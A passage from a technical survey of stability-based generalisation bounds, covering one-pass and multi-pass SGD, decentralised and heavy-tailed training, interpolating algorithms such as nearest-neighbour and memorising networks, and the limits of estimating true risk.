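has mean zero given the earlier examples. These differences are the steps of a martingale whatever the algorithm does between them, stable or not. Given the past, each one lies in an interval of length L, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/n) Σ R(w_t) ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(w_t, Z_t) + L √( log(1/δ)/(2n) ).

The right-hand side is computable because SGD evaluates each model on the next example. For a convex loss, the average of all the w_t has a true risk no higher than the left-hand side. Online-to-batch conversion is the name for using the losses recorded during an online algorithm's run to obtain a guarantee for a single model in this way.

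If the running losses are small, Freedman's method gives a tighter bound. For L = 1, the conditional variance of D_t is at most R(w_t). Suppose the average running loss over 10,000 examples is 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The bound above gives 0.0252, while Freedman's exponential supermartingale, with λ = 0.3 fixed in advance, gives 0.0138.

To compare the result with the best model, apply the same argument to the differences ℓ(w_t, Z_t) − ℓ(w*, Z_t). The remaining ingredient is a bound on how much SGD's running losses exceed those of w*. Each step satisfies

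‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η( ℓ(w_t, Z_t) − ℓ(w*, Z_t) ) + η²G².

Summing over t makes the squared distances telescope, and the average excess is at most r²/(2ηn) + ηG²/2. With η = r/(G√n), this equals Gr/√n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the averaged model has an excess risk of at most

Gr/√n + 2L √( log(1/δ)/(2n) ).

In the numerical example, this is 0.040 at δ = 0.01. It applies to both smooth losses and losses with kinks. The 2026 stability bound at γ = 0.01 was 6.0. When the Bernstein condition holds, the conditional variances shrink along with the excess risk, and Freedman's inequality reduces the second term to order log(1/δ)/n.

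The conversion also applies to methods other than SGD. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses it to build predictors from the fewest possible examples, up to logarithmic factors.

The weakness of one-pass stochastic gradient descent is that it cannot use any example twice. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) states that one pass is equivalent to fresh sampling if the order of the examples does not depend on the data. In an experiment on a dataset of 581,012 observations, with 256 used per step, the run had to stop after 2,269 steps.

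### A low true risk with a large gap

For a convex loss with kinks, one-pass SGD with η = 1/√n has an excess risk of order 1/√n but a vacuous stability bound. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) constructed a problem on which the expected generalisation gap is a constant, however large n is, so a better proof could not show that the gap is small in general.

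In their problem, each example is a long list of zeros and ones, with ones rare. The main part of the loss is the length of w over only the coordinates where the example has a one. A second part stores information about past examples in spare coordinates of w and uses it to steer SGD. At step t, SGD moves by η along a coordinate that was one in all the earlier examples. Such a coordinate always exists because there are so many coordinates. Since ones are rare, that coordinate is almost certainly zero in every later example, so no later step corrects the move.

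After n steps, the model has moved by η along about n different coordinates, a total distance of η√n = 1. Its loss is large on a typical training example, which has ones on many of these coordinates, and near zero on a fresh example, which has almost none.

The gap is therefore negative, meaning that the training risk is higher than the true risk. Koren and colleagues use the stability of regularised minimisation to show that a large positive gap is impossible here for convex losses. The trained model's true risk is within order Gr/√n of R(w*). The calculation that gave the best μ also shows that the expected minimum of the training risk is at most 2Gr/√n below R(w*). The expected gap of one-pass SGD therefore cannot exceed order Gr/√n, although it can be as low as a negative constant.

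On-average stability is equivalent to a small expected gap, so this algorithm cannot satisfy any notion of stability strong enough to control that gap. The large value in the stability table is correct, but it describes the gap, while the person using the model cares about the true risk. Regularisation does not remove the problem. With a μ-strongly convex version of the same loss and the usual step sizes 1/(μt), the gap is still of order 1/(μ√n), compared with γ of order 1/(μn) for the exact minimiser.

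If the average of the losses is convex but individual losses may not be, the training risk can be lower than the true risk by a constant, even when the true risk is near its minimum. If SGD draws n examples with replacement from the sample, a suitably weighted average of its models has an excess risk and an expected gap between training and true risk of order 1/√n. At step t, the draw is a new example with probability 1 − (t − 1)/n, so the current model is still evaluated on unseen examples at enough of the steps.

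The original construction needed a number of parameters exponential in n. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced this to order n log n, which is less unusual for modern models.

### What a second pass can do

Online-to-batch conversion breaks down as soon as SGD meets an example again, because the model already depends on it. Vansover-Hager and colleagues showed that the guarantee can disappear along with the proof. For convex Lipschitz losses that may have kinks, and from the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order

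1/(ηT) + η√T,

up to a cap at a constant, for as many as n passes. The upper half of this result follows from the stability bound of Bassily and colleagues. With η = 1/√n, the excess risk is of order 1/√n after one pass and can be a constant after two.

In their construction, SGD uses the first pass only to record which examples it has seen. Each example is a random set of directions that includes any given direction with probability 1/2, and the loss is high when w points along a direction in the set. Zero is a valid subgradient at the starting point, so SGD can stay there, apart from tiny movements that form the record. There are more than 2ⁿ directions, so with probability at least 1/2 there is one that belongs to none of the n training examples. When the first pass ends, the record determines such a direction, and SGD then moves along it. The training loss stays low, but the loss is high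 on the half of all new examples that contain the direction.

Such a walk could not start earlier, because a direction chosen halfway through the pass would belong to about half of the remaining examples, and their gradients would move SGD back along it. Drawing examples with replacement delays the start of the walk until SGD has seen every example, which takes about n log n steps, or roughly nine passes for n = 10,000.

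Reducing the step size improves the bound only slowly. The best choice for T steps is η = T^(−3/4), which gives 2T^(−1/4). Ignoring other constants, this is 0.17 after two passes over 10,000 examples, much worse than the 0.01 achievable after one pass. It takes about n passes to return to order 1/√n.

However, the constants in the lower bound are tiny. For 34 passes or more, the lower bound on excess risk is at most 1/23,883, or about 0.00004. This exceeds 1/√n only when n is above about 570 million. The theorem shows how the worst case scales, but not that a second pass does noticeable harm at ordinary sample sizes. The worst-case problem also requires 512n + 1 parameters and a loss designed to record the data.

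Such an abrupt change cannot happen for smooth convex losses, because the bound 2G²ηK grows only linearly with the number of passes K. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the exact worst case for smooth losses open. In linear regression, repeated passes can even be necessary. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies problems with d parameters and noise variance σ², where the inputs vary κ times as much in their most variable direction as in their least. For large n, one-pass SGD has an excess risk of at least order κσ²d/n under any schedule of step sizes. With unlimited passes and a suitable schedule, the excess risk approaches σ²d/(2n), with no factor of κ. A single pass learns the least variable directions too slowly, and the advantage of repetition can be arbitrarily large because κ can be.

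Worst-case stability does not distinguish these situations because it does not depend on the data distribution. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) replaces it with the mean-square change in the parameters, measured in a norm that suits the geometry of the loss. The analysis handles the dependence between the current model and the examples already used to train it, a difficulty that usually forces authors to fall back on uniform stability. Its bounds are on the expected generalisation gap, so they do not give a logarithmic dependence on δ.

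### Training on several machines

In decentralised SGD, m workers each hold n examples. At every step, each worker averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in a network and takes a gradient step on one of its own examples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*, note that earlier bounds covered only the expected gap, and that Markov's inequality turned them into a rate of 1/(δ√(mn)). For convex, smooth and Lipschitz losses with bounded values, and a step size of at most 2/β, they state a rate of

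log(1/δ)/√(mn).

With 10 workers, 1,000 examples per worker and δ = 0.01, the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 0.046, ignoring constants. The proof of the new rate uses a separate stability constant for each example on each worker and applies Fan and Lei's tail bound, which adds a factor of log(mn) that the stated rate omits.

The effect of the network needs care. The uniform-stability bound from which Wang and colleagues derive the older rate is

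2G² ( 2βη²T/(1 − λ) + ηT/(mn) ),

where λ is 0 if every worker averages with all the others and approaches 1 as the network becomes harder to cross. They set η = 1/√T and T = mn. The second term then shrinks as 1/√(mn), but the first stays at 4βG²/(1 − λ) however much data there is. That bound therefore does not support the rate they attribute to it. Making the network term as small as 1/√(mn) would require a step size of order (mn)^(−3/4), at which SGD makes little progress in T steps. A rate of 1/√(mn) at the larger step size needs an analysis that removes the network term, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Le Bars and co-authors that obtains bounds similar to those for a single machine.

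### Heavy-tailed gradients

Every stability constant so far depends on G, the largest possible gradient. In neural-network training, the gradient on a single example sometimes differs enormously from the average gradient, and researchers often model this difference as having infinite variance. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the p-th moment of this difference is at most σ^p, for some 1 < p ≤ 2.

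They study smooth non-convex losses, for which finding the lowest risk is generally infeasible, so they compare gradients instead of risks. Let ε limit the root-mean-square change in the gradient at any test point when one training example is replaced. The expected distance between the gradient of the true risk and the gradient of the training risk, both at the trained model, is then at most of order

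ε + n^(−(p−1)/p).

The exponent comes from truncating the noise. For a fixed model, if the noise is capped at a level τ, the average of n capped terms has a standard deviation of at most √(σ^p τ^(2−p)/n), and the part removed by the cap has a mean of at most σ^p/τ^(p−1). Choosing τ = σn^(1/p) makes both bounds equal to σn^(−(p−1)/p).

| p | Rate | n = 10,000, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (finite variance) | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
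| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 0.046 |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 0.22 |

Chen and colleagues apply the result to SGD with clipping, which shortens any gradient above a chosen length, and to normalised SGD, which makes every step the same length. Both methods limit how far one extreme example can move the parameters, which controls ε even though no finite G exists. A small gradient shows only that the model is near a point where the true risk is locally flat, and that risk may still be high. The bounds also hold only in expectation, so a guarantee for a single training run would again require Markov's inequality, which introduces a factor of 1/δ.

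## Interpolating and memorising algorithms

An interpolating algorithm fits its training data exactly, as one-nearest-neighbour classification and many large neural networks do. Its training error is zero, so its generalisation gap equals its true risk. A bound on the gap can therefore shrink to zero only if the true risk does, which is impossible when the labels are noisy.

### One-nearest-neighbour with 10% label noise

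Suppose a one-nearest-neighbour classifier is trained on two classes with continuously distributed inputs, and random errors independently flip 10% of labels in both the training and test data. With many training examples, a test point almost always has the same true class as its nearest neighbour. The prediction is then wrong when exactly one of their two labels is flipped, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The training error is zero because each training point is its own nearest neighbour, so the gap between test and training error approaches 0.18 as the number of training examples grows.

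A better interpolating algorithm could reduce the gap to 0.10 but no further, because no classifier can predict which fresh labels are wrong. The expected gap is at most γ, so every algorithm that always fits its training labels has γ of at least 0.10 at any sample size. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the lower bound on γ is 0.50 by the same argument.

### Leave-one-out error instead of training error

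The leave-one-out estimate tests each example on a model trained without it. For one-nearest-neighbour, that model predicts the label of the closest other training point, so the estimate is also about 0.18 here. Devroye and Wagner's 1979 bounds limit the difference between this estimate and the true risk, even though the rule memorises its data. With 12,500 examples, even the older mean-square bound places the true risk between 0.08 and 0.28 with probability 0.95.

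The same idea can show that an interpolating algorithm learns well. The Perceptron adjusts a linear classifier each time it makes a mistake, and can repeat its passes over the data until it makes none. If all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and some plane through the origin separates the classes with a margin of 0.1, it makes at most 1/0.1² = 100 mistakes in total. When it trains on 10,000 such examples, removing one on which it never made a mistake doesn't change its updates, so the final classifier still labels that example correctly. At most 100 of the 10,000 leave-one-out tests can therefore fail, so the expected true error after training on 9,999 examples is at most 0.01. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses this kind of removal to prove its Perceptron bound.

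Bousquet and colleagues point out that their 2020 proof, which already tests each example on a model trained without it, could also work with the leave-one-out estimate. The definition of uniform stability would have to exclude test points that belong to the training set. An interpolating algorithm fits every training label, so changing a training point's label changes the algorithm's prediction at that point.

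They left open how to prove useful stability results for realistic interpolating algorithms and how to replace uniform stability in the theorem with something like hypothesis stability. One-nearest-neighbour requires the weaker condition because a fresh test point very close to Zᵢ gets the label of Zᵢ. Replacing Zᵢ can therefore change the loss at that point by 1, even though such a change is rare at a random test point.

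### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The networks still reached zero training error. When trained on the correct labels, the same architectures classified most new images correctly.

The result became famous as a problem for uniform convergence, which gives no useful bound for a class of models that can fit any labels. It is just as serious for worst-case stability. When labels are random, every classifier has a true error of 0.90, so a network that fits them has a generalisation gap of 0.90. If training typically succeeds on such samples, γ must be at least 0.90, even for the 0–1 loss averaged over random seeds. Uniform stability covers every possible sample, so the same γ applies when the labels are correct,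 and a guarantee based on γ alone is vacuous even then.

Replacing the 0–1 loss with a margin loss does not help if the network fits the random labels with the required margin, because the training loss is again zero and the true risk is still at least 0.90. A stability notion that depends on the data distribution avoids this problem, since a network may be unstable on random labels but stable on real ones.

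### Measured sensitivity

Deng, He and Su (2020), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, proposed a notion of this kind. It lets the limit on the change in loss depend on both the removed example and the test point:

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S⁻ⁱ, z)| ≤ β(Zᵢ, z)/n.

Uniform stability would use the largest value of β over all pairs, M. Their bound instead averages β over test points and takes the largest such average over removed examples. Writing this value as b, they prove that, for any η > 0 and large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

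Gen(S) ≤ 2b/n + 2(2b + η + L) √( 2 log(2/δ)/n ).

To compare b with M, they measured how much removing one CIFAR-10 image changes the loss on others. Retraining a network for every image would take far too long, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect of a removal from the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained model. They applied the method to the last layer of an 18-layer network and kept the earlier layers fixed, with either pre-trained weights or random ones (a random feature model).

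| Model | Largest change for any pair | Largest average over test images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | 3.05 | 0.02 | 153 |
| Random feature model | 1.73 | 0.04 | 43 |

Removing an image mostly affects the loss on similar images. For example, removing a picture of a plane changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as on cats. A linear model did not show this pattern.

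These figures support the claim that the worst case is unrepresentative, but they do not give a useful bound for the network. The theorem holds if log(C′n)/n is at most η²/(64M²), where C′ is a constant that depends on the dimension of the data. With η = b, as Deng and colleagues suggest, and a ratio of 153, meeting this condition requires more than 25 million examples even if C′ = 1. They describe the condition as coarse, so a smaller sample may be enough. They also note that L is typically very large for neural networks.

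The measurements keep the earlier layers fixed, so they miss any effect of an example on the features that the network learns. The largest measured change is also a maximum over only one training set and one set of test images, so the true γ can be larger. Computing γ would require a maximum over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all test points, which *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) calls usually intractable for deep networks.

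### When good predictions require memorising

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that it can be impossible for any training method to be both stable and accurate when the data have a long tail, meaning that many rare types of example together make up a large share of the population.

To see the size of the effect in a simplified version of the argument, let n = 10,000 and suppose half of the population consists of 5,000 rare types, each with frequency 1/n. Each rare type has a fixed label chosen by a fair coin toss, so examples of other types don't help predict it. The other half of the population is easy to classify.

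An algorithm that memorises its data is wrong only on rare types missing from its sample, and it is wrong on those half the time. A typical sample misses about 37% of the rare types, so the algorithm's true error is 0.5 × 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.09.

Suppose an algorithm's expected 0–1 loss has uniform stability γ. If a rare type appears k times in the sample, replacing those k examples removes all information about its label, and the expected error on that type becomes 1/2. Each replacement changes the expected loss by at most γ, so the expected error on that type after training on the original sample was at least 1/2 − kγ. Since k averages 1, γ = 0.01 gives an error of at least 0.49 on the rare half and at least 0.245 in total.

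The memorising algorithm makes far fewer errors than the stable one, although its gap is about 0.09 and the stable algorithm's expected gap is at most 0.01. Choosing between them by their stability bounds would therefore lead to the worse algorithm.

Feldman's argument also covers learners that do not know which types are rare. An example that appears once may come from a type with frequency near 1/n, or it may be an outlier or a labelling mistake. If the learner cannot tell these apart, ignoring all of them adds more error than fitting all of them, so a near-optimal learner also memorises some noise. The argument depends on the shape of the tail. If the rare types in the example had frequency 1/n², 5,000 of them would make up only 0.00005 of the population, and ignoring them would add almost no error.

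### The price of stability in estimation

Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, study how accurate an estimator can be when it is required to be stable. Their worst-case notion, parameter stability, requires that replacing one data point moves the estimate by at most β, averaged over any random seed.

The rate for the mean of bounded data follows from this definition in a few lines. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1, and compare a sample in which every value is 1 with one in which every value is −1. The samples differ in n places, so the two estimates are at most nβ apart, while the true means can be 2 apart. On at least one of the samples, the error is therefore at least

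1 − nβ/2.

The sample mean has β = 2/n, and at that value the lower bound on the error is zero. For a smaller β, the sample mean multiplied by nβ/2 satisfies the constraint, and its error on the two extreme samples equals the lower bound.

With n = 10,000, the sample mean has β = 0.0002 and a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01. If β can be at most 0.0001, the worst-case error is at least 0.5. Halving the permitted sensitivity therefore increases the worst-case error at least 50-fold. Chakraborty and colleagues call this a sharp transition because the estimator is either almost useless or as good as an unconstrained one, except when β is close to a critical level.

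The trade-off is more gradual for heavy-tailed data. Suppose the values have no upper limit but their mean square is at most 1. If every value is clipped to lie between −τ and τ, the mean has β = 2τ/n and a bias of at most 1/τ, or 2/(nβ). With n = 10,000, reducing β from 0.02 to 0.002 raises the bound on the bias from 0.01 to 0.1.

No other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The proof compares data that always equal 0 with data that equal 2nβ with probability 1/(2nβ)² and 0 otherwise, for nβ at least 1/2. The means differ by 1/(2nβ). The two samples can be drawn so that they differ in 1/(4nβ²) places on average. The estimates then differ by at most 1/(4nβ) on average, so one of the two expected errors must be at least 1/(8nβ).

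Chakraborty and colleagues also study a weaker constraint, which averages over which data point changes but must still hold for every dataset. Reaching a given accuracy for bounded means requires β of roughly the same order under either constraint, but the weaker one is much easier to satisfy for heavy-tailed means.

### Whose error can be estimated at all

A bound on the generalisation gap is one way to estimate the true risk from the training sample. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, ask when any method can do this. They call an algorithm estimable if some function of the sample comes within ε of the algorithm's true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution under consideration. The function may use complete knowledge of the algorithm.

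Their first result concerns estimates of the true error that use only the sample and the trained model, not the algorithm. Suppose d inputs have coin-toss labels and the sample covers n of them. One algorithm always prefers a particular classifier, which happens to be correct, and returns it. Another picks the same classifier at random from all those that fit the sample. The sample and the model are identical in both cases, so the estimate is too, but the true error is 0 in the first and typically about (1 − n/d)/2 in the second. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least half of this difference in one of the cases, or about 1/8 when n = d/2.

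This result does not apply to stability bounds, because they use the algorithm, but the second result does. A parity function labels a string of bits by whether a fixed, hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings.

Suppose the strings have 100 random bits, n = 20, and the algorithm looks for a parity function of the first 20 bits that fits the sample. On about 29% of samples, exactly one such function fits, whatever the labels are. The true error is then 0 if the true function uses only the first 20 bits, and 1/2 if it also uses other bits. When the true function is chosen at random within each case, these samples have the same distribution in both cases, so any estimate of the error is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them. If the two cases are equally likely, an error this large occurs at least 14%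 of the time, which is the figure in the theorem. The figure rises to 32% for deterministic algorithms of this type when n is at least 6.

The parity learner succeeds on some problems because it is biased towards certain functions, and the same bias makes its success impossible to verify from the sample. The learner is also very unstable, since changing one training label on these samples makes it output a different parity function, which reverses half of its predictions.

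In 2025, Gastpar and colleagues made the connection with stability explicit. They proved that every class with a large enough VC dimension d contains a set of functions for which risk is hard to estimate from samples of at most √d/10 examples. If an algorithm returns a member of this set whenever one fits the data, no estimate can predict its true risk to within 1/4 with probability above 5/6. They also showed that an algorithm's risk can be estimated if the algorithm is stable under the removal of several examples. This is plausible because one can set those examples aside, train on the rest and measure the error on them. Stability then ensures that the model trained on the full sample has nearly the same risk.

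Stability is sufficient but not necessary for estimating the true risk. If only one distribution is possible, anyone who knows it can compute the true risk of any model, even if the algorithm is unstable. Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation V_α*, summarise the general criterion from the 2025 work as requiring that the conditional variance of the true risk given the sample be small. For the parity learner, the risk on the ambiguous samples is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so this variance is 1/16. The general lower bound leaves open how to estimate the risk when n lies between √d and d.

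### Stability as an explanation of deep learning

The case for stability is strongest for simpler models, such as kernel methods. These fit functions that are linear in a possibly very large set of features, and many such functions can fit the same data exactly. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, the minimum norm ERM solution is the most stable*, show that the one with the smallest norm has the best leave-one-out stability. This stability depends on the condition number of the kernel matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to being singular. For random kernel matrices, the resulting test error follows a double-descent curve, rising as the model becomes just large enough to fit the data and falling again as it grows further.

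In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to deep networks that fit labels of 1 and −1 with the smallest possible weights. They assume that the early layers already produce a stable signal and that the next layer's weight matrix is close to rank one, so it passes on essentially one number. The whole network's prediction is then stable at most test points. They also construct a network without the low-rank layer whose early layers are stable but whose output still changes by a constant when one training example is replaced.

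Their result avoids two weaknesses of the stability bounds for SGD on non-convex losses. Those bounds are usually vacuous when the number of steps far exceeds n, which is when networks tend to interpolate. They also require the parameters to stay close, although very different weights can compute the same function. But the new result assumes that the early layers are stable instead of proving it, and its constants are large. Suppose some network fits all the data with every layer's norm at most 2. For a network of depth 10 whose second layer has rank exactly one, the theorem multiplies the instability of the early signal by at least 2¹⁹, or about 520,000.

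Assuming that a network with bounded weights fits the data, however large n becomes, also rules out random labels. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, make a related assumption for shallow networks trained by gradient descent. Some condition on the data is needed because an algorithm that fits every sample cannot be stable on random labels. Stability can therefore explain good performance only if we can also explain why real data satisfy the condition.

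*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that classical stability is often uninformative for interpolating models, partly because researchers usually bound changes in parameters instead of predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns that the worst-case stability condition can be too strong for large non-convex models. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* objects more broadly that theory can explain why training and test error are close, but not why a method fits a new problem well in the first place. However, if a network already has zero training error, showing that the two errors are close would be enough to explain its low test error.

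Measures that depend on the data have had more success with large networks. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022) bounds the expected generalisation gap by how much information a trained model contains about which example was left out of its training set. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds on large image-classification tasks.
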